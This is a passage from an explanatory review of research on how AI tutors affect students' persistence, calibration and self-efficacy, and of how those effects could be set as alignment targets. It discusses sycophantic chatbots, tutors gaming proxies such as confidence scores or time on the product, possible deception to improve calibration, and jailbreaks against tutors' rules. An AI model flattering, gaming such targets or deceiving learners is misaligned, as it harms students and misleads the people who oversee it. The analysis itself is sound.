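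Students without the AI help button improved by 64%, compared with 30% for those with it, according to Poulidis's article in INSEAD Knowledge, *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Students with the button played 24% fewer training games. They pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the last. In surveys afterwards, many said using it had reduced their sense of accomplishment and made training less rewarding. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the gap in skill remained weeks after the training ended.

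The number of games students played is the most direct measure of persistence here. Over three months, students with the button played fewer games, even though they did better in their training games for most of that time. A lack of success therefore can't easily explain why they played less. The result fits the idea that people get less satisfaction from a success when they credit it to outside help.

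Playing less must also explain part of the gap in learning. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, 24% fewer games would have reduced a gain of 64% to about 49%. The remaining difference, from 49% to 30%, would come from learning less in each game. Poulidis and colleagues found that the losses came from requests in positions that were hard for the student but within reach. Requests in trivial or hopelessly difficult positions made little difference. This finding is less reliable than the comparison between the groups because students chose when to press the button.

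One student told the researchers that using the button wouldn't help them win against humans later. Glessmer notes that 40% of the students who had the button picked a version without any tips when asked what kind of training they would choose in future. The button did less harm to students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but it harmed stronger players about as much as weaker ones.

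The study shows that one design decision, whether to reveal the answer on request, can change how much students practise. It does not show that AI tutors in general reduce persistence. Both groups had AI help, and both improved more than club members who did not use the platform, although those members were not randomly assigned. The button also remained available throughout, so practice fell while students still had the AI. The number of training games doesn't measure whether they would have given up sooner in a hard game without it.

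*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 75 people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with low-cost AI help, high-cost AI help or no help, and finally without AI again. People with low-cost help asked for it more often than people with high-cost help. From the first phase to the last, their speed rose by 1.32 correct objects a minute, compared with 1.66 for people with high-cost help and 1.95 for people with none. This order is consistent with the chess results, but the difference between low-cost help and no help was not significant by the usual standard.

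Some evidence also comes from ordinary schoolwork. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million learning interactions recorded over ten years in ALEKS, an online system for practising mathematics. They conclude that generative AI has reduced both the time students spend on problems and the knowledge they build. The study was observational, so other changes over the decade could have contributed. Finishing faster with a chatbot also doesn't necessarily mean giving up sooner without one.

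### Boredom on the next task

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports how people said they felt when they went back to working alone. In four online experiments, 3,562 people did short professional tasks such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a different one without it, while others did both alone.

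ChatGPT improved people's work while they used it, but the improvement didn't carry over to the next task, which they did without AI. People reported 11% less intrinsic motivation and 20% more boredom when they switched to that task, according to Fortune (2025). They also felt more in control.

People felt more in control and more bored when they worked alone after using AI. If they had lost faith in their own ability, we might expect them to feel less in control, so the results fit better with the idea that ordinary work seems slow after working with AI. The boredom also appeared on a new task, as we would expect if their expectations had shifted. But feeling in control of a task is not quite the same as believing you can do it well, so this is only a hint.

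The participants in these experiments were adults doing brief office tasks, with little reason to care about the result. They only rated their feelings, so the experiments don't show that anyone stopped sooner or tried less hard. Results from learning tasks are less worrying. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* summarises an experiment by Fan et al. (2025) in which 117 people wrote essays with different kinds of support. ChatGPT improved the essays and had no detectable effect on intrinsic motivation, although people using it monitored their own work less.

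### When students know the AI will go

University students behaved quite differently in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025). In a Berlin laboratory, 334 students had 25 minutes to study an excerpt from an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another could also question an AI tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes. Everyone then took a test without the text or the tutor and earned €0.25 for each correct answer. They had already taken a similar test on an earlier excerpt, so they knew roughly what to expect.

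Students with unlimited access to the tutor read for 5.7 minutes on average before asking anything, and then used it gradually more. Fischer and colleagues had predicted that these students would turn to the tutor too early and learn less than those who had to wait. The unlimited-access group scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than students with only the text. The group that had to wait scored 0.13 higher, which was not significant. The difference between the two tutor groups was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.066), so waiting may not have been worse.

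The paper's title slightly overstates its evidence. Fischer and colleagues measured how long students read before the first question, but not how much they read after it. Students without the tutor had nothing to do but read for 25 minutes, so the tutor must have replaced some reading, though not enough to make students learn less.

The students also rated how much they enjoyed taking the test. Wu and colleagues found boredom among people who had just lost the AI, but here, students who had just lost the tutor after using it throughout enjoyed the test about as much as students who had never had it. Their average enjoyment was 0.04 standard deviations higher, with a confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.27, so a large drop in enjoyment is unlikely.

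Students could not skip any part of this experiment or leave early, so Fischer and colleagues could not observe whether they gave up. It also lasted only 75 minutes. Unlike the students in the fractions experiments, these students were preparing for a test they would take alone and earned more by doing well, differences that may matter to a teacher. Under those conditions, most of them seem to have used the AI to understand the text. The gains were largest among students who said they rarely procrastinate, though the researchers treat this result as only suggestive. Students who put off hard work might need more protection from an assistant that gives answers.

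Less effort during practice doesn't always mean less learning. In *Learning not cheating* (2025), Lira, Rogers and colleagues had people practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool. Those with the tool spent less time, pressed fewer keys and said they had made less effort, yet their writing improved more. In another experiment, people who practised with the tool did better than those who practised alone, but no better than those who only saw an AI-written letter they couldn't edit. A later version of the paper, *Coach not crutch*, suggests that people learned from the AI's examples.

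A tutor that shortens practice might be harming students or just teaching them efficiently, and a record of time spent can't distinguish the two. This is a problem for any argument that treats effort itself as what needs protecting. The type of task probably matters. Students can imitate a finished cover letter's structure, tone and choice of detail when they write the next one. But the bare answer to a fraction problem shows almost nothing about how to solve another, so a student who has only been given answers may have good reason to skip the next problem.

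## Do students come to think they know more than they do?

Students who wrongly think they have mastered the material with a chatbot's help have no reason to go back and practise, and may only discover their mistake in the exam. The calibration gap measures this overconfidence as the success a student expects minus the success they achieve on an unaided test. Few trials of AI tutors have measured the gap, but a large trial in a Turkish high school came fairly close to doing so.

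### Two chatbots and a mathematics exam

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes four 90-minute sessions with nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books, laptops or AI. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

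The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others had a chatbot called GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same language model, GPT-4, but had instructions to give hints without revealing the full solution. Teachers also supplied it with correct solutions and lists of common mistakes.

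After each exam, students rated how well they had done and how much they had learned. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the details. In the table, the chatbot groups' scores are adjusted for differences such as previous grades, and the ratings are in standard deviations.

| | Practice score | Exam score | Students' rating of their exam performance, compared with the textbook group |
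|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% | – |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% | −0.02 |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% | +0.13 |

Students with GPT Base did worse on the exam than the textbook group but did not rate their performance or their learning significantly lower. Students with GPT Tutor did no better than the textbook group but thought they had done better. Bastani and colleagues conclude that both GPT groups were too optimistic.

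The evidence is clearer for GPT Tutor, though the effect was small. A rise of 0.13 standard deviations would move an average student to about the 55th percentile, and students with GPT Tutor did not rate their learning significantly higher. The result for GPT Base is harder to interpret because students' ratings were only loosely related to their scores. Students with better previous grades scored higher and rated themselves higher, but their ratings rose only about half as much as their scores, measured in standard deviations. If the loss from GPT Base lowered ratings in the same proportion, they should have fallen by about 0.1, which is within the survey's margin of error of 0.15, so these students may have noticed part of the loss.

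One possible reason students with GPT Tutor overrated their exam performance is that they had just solved about two thirds of some very similar problems, with the chatbot confirming their correct answers. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor was also instructed to be encouraging and to let students know they were capable of working out the problem. The trial can't show whether the success or the encouragement mattered more.

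Students answered the survey about an exam they had just finished, and the possible answers included "Average" and "Above Average", which invite comparison with classmates. The survey did not measure self-efficacy, for example by having students estimate how many similar problems they could solve alone next week.

### When learning more feels like learning less

Students can also underestimate how much they learned from a lesson. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in introductory physics courses to active classes or to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors. Both groups got the same content and handouts. Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less, and each difference was roughly half a standard deviation.

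In interviews reported by The Hechinger Report, students complained that the active classes felt "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their errors. Deslauriers thinks a superb lecture gives students a misleading feeling of learning, because they forget much of it within an hour.

In the Turkish study, the students who overrated how well they did on the exam had used the chatbot that gave hints. This doesn't fit neatly with the physics study, which might lead us to expect students to overrate a chatbot that explains everything fluently, like the lecture, and underrate a tutor that asks questions, like the active class. Perhaps hints feel productive when they end in a confirmed answer, whereas the physics students weren't sure their mistakes had been corrected. People in the fence experiment also liked a questioning tutor that usually led them to the correct equation.

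The physics result also doesn't hold everywhere. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial in which students experienced both formats, medical students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that students this advanced may be better at judging their own learning, but their measure of "feeling of learning" also covered enjoyment and the instructor's effectiveness. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, a survey of students in ordinary courses, found results closer to Deslauriers's. In classes with little group activity, 77% of students said they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it, though the survey did not assign students to classes at random. Together, these studies suggest that students' ratings of their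 learning can be wrong in either direction, so we can't correct them by assuming that everyone is a little overconfident.

### Do people become overconfident after using AI?

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) reports the experiment that most resembles the Turkish trial. The researchers tested several AI designs with 85 participants on two learning tasks. People who used a standard chatbot thought they understood the material well but learned the least. Guided hints produced the largest learning gains without a proportional increase in frustration. Another design, which used "future-self explanations", took more mental effort but brought people's perceived understanding closest to their actual understanding. These comparisons are between AI designs, so they don't show whether people would have judged their understanding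 more accurately with a textbook.

The Middlebury essay experiment, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found no such overconfidence. A week after studying a topic with or without AI, students took a test without AI and then guessed how many questions they had got right. The group that had access to AI guessed 37.2% and the other group 37.8%, while the average score was 51.2%. Access to AI raised scores by about 4 percentage points but did not raise students' guesses.

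Contractor and Reyes found that some students did overestimate the AI. Those who had worked without it thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points, more than six times its actual effect. Those who had been allowed to use it estimated 3.0 points, which was about right.

*Beyond Access* (2026), another small study, also found mixed results in a single statistics course. Students with unrestricted use of a language model tended to be underconfident, while students without one tended to be overconfident. Students with guided access judged themselves most accurately. The researchers describe these results as exploratory.

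The timing of students' ratings may explain some of the disagreement. The Middlebury students guessed their scores after trying the questions without AI, so they had a recent reminder of what they didn't know. Someone who has only read a chatbot's explanation may judge their understanding by how clear the explanation was. But the Turkish students also gave their ratings after an unaided exam, so timing can't fully explain the disagreement.

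In *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), 58% of physics students agreed that help from a language model can leave them with a false sense of confidence, and 23% disagreed. Asked the same question about help from an instructor, 67% of students agreed less strongly than they had about AI. But knowing about the risk may not help students much with a particular problem, because a false sense of understanding feels the same as a real one.

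Other experiments measure people's confidence in work they did with AI. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people problems that usually have a tempting wrong answer. A typical problem of this kind is "If five machines make five toys in five minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 toys?" Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some problems and wrong on others.

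In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people consulted the chatbot on more than half of the problems. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had made an error. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done on each problem did not remove the effect on accuracy.

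Confidence in an answer from a usually reliable source is reasonable, but it differs from confidence in oneself. A student could be 95% sure that a ribbon is nine eighths of a metre long because a chatbot said so, and still doubt that she could solve the next ribbon problem alone. The experiments show that people check AI answers too little, but not that they think they could have found the answers themselves.

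An experiment by Fernandes and colleagues (2026) addresses that question slightly more directly. As described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), people solved problems from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with help from a language model. They scored about 3 points higher than an existing benchmark for people without AI, but overestimated their performance by about 4 points. Usually the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. That pattern was weak or absent here, so stronger performers were also overconfident. But people were rating a score they had achieved with help, and we can't tell how much of it they credited to themselves.

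### Does flattery make it worse?

A chatbot might also inflate confidence by agreeing with users or praising them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In its experiments, people discussed a personal conflict with either a flattering or a more neutral AI. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, flattery made people feel more in the right, by about 62% when they responded to an imaginary conflict and 25% when they chatted about a real one. These experiments were about personal conflicts, and feeling right in a conflict has little to do with feeling able to do schoolwork.

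*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), reports that brief conversations with flattering chatbots made people more certain of their opinions and more likely to see themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence. The chatbots' one-sided facts explained the increase in certainty, while their validation explained why people enjoyed the conversations. This suggests that a tutor that never compliments students could still make them too sure of their answers if it gave them only supporting evidence.

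In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule with feedback from an AI. People who used an ordinary chatbot were about as overconfident in their guesses as people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm them, and few in either group found the rule. People found it much more often when the AI's examples did not depend on their guess. A student who asks "Is it because you flip the second fraction?" and sees only examples that fit that idea could become more certain in the same way, even if the tutor never praises them.

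These studies measured quite different kinds of confidence:

| Study | What people judged | Was it belief in their own unaided ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Their performance on an unaided exam | Partly, but looking back |
| Contractor and Reyes | Their score on an unaided test | Partly, but looking back |
| Eleftheriou and colleagues | Their understanding of the material | Partly |
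| Fernandes and colleagues | Their score with AI help | No |
| Shaw and Nave | Their confidence when AI was available | No |
| *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* | Whether their guess at a rule was right | No |
| Rathje and colleagues | Their opinions, and traits such as intelligence | Only in very general terms |
| Cheng and colleagues | Whether they were in the right | No |

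There is good evidence that AI can make people too sure of particular answers and opinions, but much weaker evidence that it makes students overestimate what they can do alone. The evidence of overestimation comes mainly from the Turkish trial and the experiment by Eleftheriou and colleagues, while the Middlebury experiment suggests the opposite.

### Is higher self-efficacy good in itself?

Even if AI makes students more confident than their skill justifies, that could be worthwhile if it led them to work harder and their skill eventually caught up. Confident students do tend to get better results, but this could be because good results make students confident.

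Talsma, Schüz and colleagues (2018), in *I believe, therefore I achieve (and vice versa)*, tried to separate the effect of self-efficacy on performance from the effect of performance on self-efficacy. They pooled 11 studies of 2,688 people that had measured both self-efficacy and academic performance at least twice. Among people who started with the same self-efficacy, performance one standard deviation higher predicted later self-efficacy 0.205 standard deviations higher. Among people who started with the same performance, self-efficacy one standard deviation higher predicted later performance only 0.071 standard deviations higher.

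If the second figure is a causal effect, a tutor that raised self-efficacy by half a standard deviation without teaching anything would improve later performance by less than 0.04 standard deviations. The true effect may be even smaller, because something unmeasured, such as a supportive parent, could have raised both self-efficacy and performance. But the average might also hide larger benefits for students held back by a lack of confidence.

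Jeffrey Vancouver, a psychologist at Ohio University, has argued that greater self-efficacy can do harm. His explanation comes from control theory, in which people work to close the gap between where they are and where they want to be. Someone with more self-efficacy may think they have already closed the gap and stop working. In *Two Studies Examining the Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance* (2002), Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues had 87 undergraduates play a logic game several times and raised the self-efficacy of 43 of them. Those students did worse on the next game. In a second study, with 104 undergraduates, higher self-efficacy led to overconfidence and more logical errors.

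*When Self-Efficacy Negatively Relates to Motivation and Performance in a Learning Context* (Vancouver and Kendall, 2006) found a similar pattern in a real course. Students who were more confident than their classmates got better exam results. But when a student felt more confident than usual before an exam, they tended to study less and do worse. A survey that compared students with one another would have found only the positive relationship. For a tutor, comparing a student with themselves over time matters more, since the tutor changes that student's confidence from week to week.

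Bandura and Edwin Locke, a psychologist known for research on goals, replied in *Negative Self-Efficacy and Goal Effects Revisited* (2003). They cited nine meta-analyses in which higher self-efficacy was associated with better motivation and performance, as well as experiments in which people did better after their self-efficacy was raised. They also rejected Vancouver's account of motivation, arguing that people do more than close gaps, because those who reach a goal and feel capable often set themselves a harder one.

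This is a good reply to the claim that self-efficacy is generally harmful, but a weaker one to Vancouver's narrower point. Much of the evidence in the meta-analyses compares different people, and the exam study also found a positive relationship in that kind of comparison. The argument about goals also depends on the situation, because a student revising for a fractions test mainly has to decide when to stop, whereas a chess player who feels capable can look for a stronger opponent.

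Bandura had recognised this problem in *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency* (1982), which distinguished using a skill from acquiring one. High self-efficacy helps people use a skill they already have, but learners who feel supremely capable may see little need to prepare. Gavriel Salomon's experiment, *Television Is "Easy" and Print Is "Tough"* (1984), fits this. Sixth-graders who felt more able to learn from print put in more mental effort when reading, but those who felt more able to learn from television put in less when watching. If students regard a chatbot as an easy way to learn, greater confidence might also lead them to put in less effort.

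Bandura still thought some optimism was useful. In *Social Foundations of Thought and Action* (1986), he suggested that people benefit most from slightly overestimating what they can currently do, because this leads them to attempt challenging but realistic tasks. A student who can solve six problems out of ten and expects to solve seven may try the harder exercises and learn from them. If she expects to solve all ten, she may not practise at all. The case for mild optimism seems stronger when students are choosing what to try than when they are deciding whether they have revised enough.

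### What a rise in confidence can mean

A rise in self-efficacy after AI tutoring could therefore mean that students judge their ability more accurately or that they overestimate it. Suppose that Ines and her classmate Tomas both expect to solve 40% of a set of fractions problems before working with a tutor, and 70% afterwards. Ines could solve 70% all along, so her new estimate is right. Tomas could solve 40% at the start and still can, but he has mistaken the tutor's work for his own. They would give the same questionnaire answers, and neither one's test scores would improve, because neither got better at fractions. Researchers can tell them apart only by comparing what each student expects to solve with what that student can solve alone.

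The direction of effect found by Talsma and colleagues suggests that when confidence and unaided scores rise together, which is the more usual case, most of the confidence is probably a result of the learning. A school therefore shouldn't count it as a second benefit that will produce much more learning. If confidence rises and unaided scores don't, as seems to have happened with GPT Tutor, the first thing to check is whether students have started to practise less. The Turkish trial did not measure how much students revised at home.

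Unchanged confidence is also ambiguous. A tutor that improved students' skills while correcting their overconfidence could leave average self-efficacy the same, which would be a good result. This is another possible explanation for the trials that found more learning but no clear rise in self-efficacy, although those trials did not measure calibration well enough to test it.

### When capable students lose confidence

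Students can also come to think they know less than they do. A capable student may underrate herself if a tutor always supplies the first step, or solves in seconds a problem that takes her five minutes. A tutor designed only to prevent overconfidence could make this worse by repeatedly warning her that she might not really understand.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. The students in *Beyond Access* who had unrestricted AI tended to be underconfident, but the study was small. The Middlebury students underestimated their scores by about 14 percentage points, whether or not they had used AI. Some of that gap may come from guessing rather than underconfidence, because the test was multiple choice and students may have counted only the answers they felt they knew. If each question had four options, someone who knew 37% of the answers and guessed the rest would score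 about 53% on average, close to the actual result.

Underconfidence may still last longer than overconfidence. An overconfident student will probably take the next test and see the result, but a student who doubts herself may avoid difficult problems or hand them to an assistant, and so never find out that she could have solved them. Bandura made this argument about fears in 1977, writing that people who give up too early keep their low expectations because they miss the experiences that would correct them. Vancouver's later work also found that people who doubted they could reach a goal at all put in little effort, and that greater self-efficacy reduced effort only among those who had decided to try. Raising the confidence of a capable student who has stopped trying could therefore increase her effort, even if the same encouragement would make a more confident classmate complacent.

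## How could these effects be written as goals for an AI tutor?

"Raise students' confidence" would be a poor goal for an AI tutor, because encouragement that gets one student trying again can make a more confident classmate complacent. Developers need an alignment target, a statement of what an AI system should bring about or avoid that is precise enough to train and test against. Most such targets depend on a proxy, something people measure because what they care about is hard to measure. A questionnaire score can be a fairly good proxy for confidence as long as nobody is trying to raise it. A model trained to raise the score may learn to do so in ways that don't help the student.

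### Three tutors and five simple targets

In a hypothetical experiment, a school randomly assigns similar classes to three AI tutors for a term. Tutor A praises every attempt and gives the first step of each problem. Tutor B gives hints, but fewer as students improve, and ends each session with problems to solve alone. Tutor C teaches the mathematics as well as tutor B does, but dwells on every mistake and keeps warning students that they may not really understand. At the end of the term, students predict their score on a fractions test and then take it without AI. All the numbers are invented.

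| | Tutor A | Tutor B | Tutor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score students expect | 80% | 65% | 45% |
| Unaided score | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Calibration gap (percentage points) | +30 | 0 | −20 |
| Satisfaction with the tutor (out of 10) | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Time using the tutor each week | 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Time on a hard problem without AI before stopping | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |

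A school that looked only at test scores could rule out tutor A but would have no reason to prefer tutor B to tutor C, because Ines would score the same with either. With tutor C, however, she can solve 13 problems out of 20 but expects to solve 9. She may therefore choose an easier mathematics course next year, or give a homework assistant problems she could have done herself.

Other targets do separate the tutors, though not always in the right direction.

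| Target | Behaviour it rewards | Tutor it picks |
|---|---|---|
| Higher reported confidence | Making students feel sure of themselves | A |
| Satisfaction | Making sessions pleasant | A |
| Time on the product | Keeping students in the program | C |
| Small calibration gap | Matching expectations to ability | B |
| Unaided persistence | Preparing students to keep going alone | B |

An AI tutor can raise students' reported confidence by setting easy problems, doing the hard steps itself or telling every student they are brilliant. These are all easier than teaching the material, and a questionnaire given right after the session would probably not distinguish the confidence they produce from confidence that comes from learning.

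Satisfaction has a similar weakness, because students often like quick answers and agreement. An agreeable tutor may also affect how they respond to other people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), as summarised by the Stanford SCALE Initiative, people used flattering AI for three weeks and by the end were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. The study concerned personal advice, but a child used to constant approval might also find a teacher's corrections harder to take. Developers still shouldn't ignore satisfaction, because children won't learn much from a tutor they don't want to use.

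Tutor C scores highest on time spent on the product because its students don't trust their own work and keep going back to check it. A model could increase the time further by giving vague hints or asking another question whenever a student tries to leave. The measure is tempting because more time can also mean that students are working hard at something worthwhile.

A small calibration gap is a better target, but a student who expects to solve 20% of the problems and does so has no gap. Tutor A could close its gap by teaching its students enough about fractions to raise their scores by 30 points or by lowering their expectations by 30 points, and lowering expectations is much quicker. The measure should also ignore the gap's sign. If developers told a model to make the signed gap as low as possible, tutor C's −20 would count as better than tutor B's zero.

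Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out in a class average, so developers might instead average the size of each student's gap between confidence and accuracy. But chance then creates a gap even for students who judge their ability perfectly. On a ten-question test, that gap averages about 12 points for students who can solve 65% of such questions. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) measures calibration with expected calibration error, which groups answers by how confident people were in them, compares confidence with accuracy in each group, and averages the differences. This measure uses every question, but it still takes many answers to give a stable figure.

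A tutor could improve students' calibration by misleading them. If students' confidence tends to follow the confidence an AI displays, a tutor that pretended to doubt one of Tomas's correct answers would lower his inflated expectations. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) treats a related conflict as an alignment problem, since an AI that misjudges its own accuracy can make people better at judging theirs. A calibration target therefore needs a separate rule against deception.

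Students' persistence without help seems close to what parents and teachers want, but a tutor could increase it by making students ashamed to stop. A student might then spend 40 minutes on a problem that can't be solved because of a misprint. Skipping a problem or asking a teacher is sometimes sensible, so it would be better to reward the tutor when students try a new method after failing than to reward it for how long they keep working. Developers would also have to choose the test problems themselves, because a tutor that could choose them would score best by picking ones nobody gives up on.

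### A limit on harm

A developer could instead keep learning as the main goal and limit how much harm a tutor may do in achieving it:

maximise *S*(tutor), subject to *H*(tutor) − *H*(usual teaching) ≤ *m*

Here *S* is the average score on an unaided test, *H* is a measure of harm, and *m* is the margin, the most additional harm that people are willing to accept. Suppose *H* is the average size of the calibration gap, which is 5 points for students taught as usual, and the margin is 10 points. Tutor A adds 25 points to the gap and tutor C adds 15, so both exceed the margin. Tutor B reduces the gap by 5 points, so it is the only one that qualifies. If the margin were 15, tutor C would also qualify, and it would be chosen over tutor B even if its average test score were only one point higher.

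An alternative to limiting harm is to subtract it from learning and maximise the result. Suppose one tutor's drills raise test scores by 20 points but lower enjoyment by 15, while a gentler tutor raises scores by 10 and leaves enjoyment unchanged. If a point of enjoyment counts half as much as a point on the test, the drills come out ahead, with a total of 12.5 against 10. A limit of 5 points on lost enjoyment would rule out the drills, however much they taught. In practice, engineers often train a model to respect a limit by subtracting a penalty, raising the penalty's weight while the model exceeds the limit and lowering it when the model is safely within it.

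The limit protects only the outcomes included in *H*, so a tutor that stays within a limit on anxiety might still bore students. Separate limits for confidence, enjoyment and unaided persistence would cover more, but each needs its own measurements. If a little more unpleasantness always produces a little more learning, the tutor that teaches most within the limit will cause as much harm as the limit allows. People should therefore set the margin at a level of harm they would accept, not at one they assume will never occur.

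### Choosing the margin

Medical researchers face a similar choice in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. They have to set the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose one that the treatment passes. Researchers studying a tutor could start by asking students, parents and teachers how much lost enjoyment they would accept for a given improvement at fractions. The answers may be more useful if the questions describe the loss concretely, such as two more children in a class of 30 saying they dislike mathematics. Researchers could also look for the size of loss at which students' behaviour changes, for instance when fewer choose mathematics the following year.

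Ordinary differences between classrooms offer a rough guide to how much an AI tutor should be allowed to affect pupils' emotions. If changing teachers often alters pupils' enjoyment by 0.1 standard deviations, a limit of 0.01 for the tutor would be oddly strict. But a harm isn't necessarily acceptable just because it's common, especially if the same tutor reaches a million children.

A trial also has to be big enough to show that a tutor is within the margin, because finding no significant harm isn't enough. The usual rule is that the whole confidence interval must exclude harm larger than the margin. In the classroom comparison by Cen and colleagues, self-efficacy was slightly higher with the tutor than with paper, but the interval extended down to −0.26 standard deviations. That tutor would pass with a margin of 0.3 but fail with one of 0.2.

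A tutor that does no harm needs a trial with about 390 students in each group to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.2, and about 1,570 in each group with a margin of 0.1. The AI tool for teachers that lowered students' intrinsic motivation by 0.11 would exceed the 0.1 margin but would be within the 0.2 margin if the estimate were precise enough.

An average can also hide harm to a minority. In the Dutch drawing experiment, inflated praise clearly discouraged only the children with the lowest self-esteem, perhaps one in ten. To protect such children, a developer would have to apply the limit to them separately and recruit enough of them to check it.

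### What published rules already ask for

Companies and governments have already published rules relevant to these effects. Most of the rules cover what an AI system does, not how students feel as a result.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the version of 29 October 2026 has five underlying values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That is close to what a good tutor does. But KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

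The new Spec warns against optimising for immediate approval, which would rule out satisfaction as the only target. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out what a user might regret, but should leave the decision to them. If Ines asks for the answer to her fractions homework, a model that follows the Spec might suggest she try a step first. If she insists, and nobody has set the model up as a tutor, it will probably give her the answer.

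Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar approach to reliance. It accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. The constitution also opposes flattery and says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. As Mowshowitz observes, it emphasises character, whereas the Model Spec relies more on principles and rules of action.

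Google wrote its LearnLM principles specifically for teaching. A tutor that follows them should encourage active learning, manage cognitive load (how much a student has to hold in mind at once), adapt to the learner, stimulate curiosity and deepen metacognition, the awareness of one's own thinking. Curiosity is a feeling, and good metacognition should include knowing what one can do alone. However, a principle like "stimulate curiosity" leaves open how curious students should become and who will check.

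The UK Department for Education's product safety standards are much more specific. The current version, *Generative AI* (2026), dates from 19 January and applies to England. By default, products for learners should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. They should start with hints, ask for the student's own attempt, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. They should also report to teachers how often students ask the system to do their thinking for them.

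Several of the standards directly concern feelings. Products should not flatter students, display unjustified confidence, or use guilt or fear to motivate them. They should not try to prolong use and should have time limits that students can't bypass. They should look for signs of distress and direct students to human help. They should not present themselves as people, so they should avoid phrases like "I think" except in exercises such as foreign-language role-play.

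Tutor A would break these rules because it flatters students and supplies the first step before they have tried anything. Tutor C, which criticises every slip, could probably comply with most of them. The time limits might shorten its sessions, but its criticism isn't obviously an attempt to use fear, and the standards include a warning about too much confidence but none about too little. Under the standards, developers should also publish a child-development impact plan with design hypotheses, outcome measures and review dates. This plan comes closest to an alignment target, but developers choose the outcomes, and the standards don't define how much harm is too much.

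Some of the standards could also hinder useful teaching. In the cover-letter experiments, people learned from finished examples written by AI, yet the standards rule out showing complete worked examples by default. Under the standards, a product's prompts also should not lead students to disclose their feelings. This protects children's privacy but makes it harder for a tutor to notice that a student has come to dread fractions.

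It is too early to know whether the rules have changed the products children use. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) welcomed the new sections, many of which reflect what students said in consultations, but suspected that many tools in schools would not yet meet them.

### How a target becomes training

The simplest way to apply a target is to put it in the model's instructions, as Bastani and colleagues did when they told GPT Tutor to give hints and encouragement. A developer can do this in an afternoon, but students can often talk a model out of its instructions. According to Stanford SCALE Initiative, in *Eduzone* (2026), attempts to get language models to break their rules succeeded in up to 80.3% of cases on average when the attempts concerned academic misconduct. Instructions also specify only how the tutor behaves, so a developer who writes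 "be encouraging" still doesn't know whether students end the term more or less confident.

Developers can also have experts rate a model's replies, then train it to produce replies they would rate highly. Google used ratings from teaching experts when developing LearnLM. Experts can recognise a clear explanation or a patient tone, but they can only predict how a child would react. They may approve of a probing question without knowing whether the tutor has already asked the child several that evening.

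Reinforcement learning can train a tutor using results instead of opinions. The program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward based on what follows, and gradually favours the actions that led to higher rewards. This training takes far more practice than real students could provide, so researchers often simulate students.

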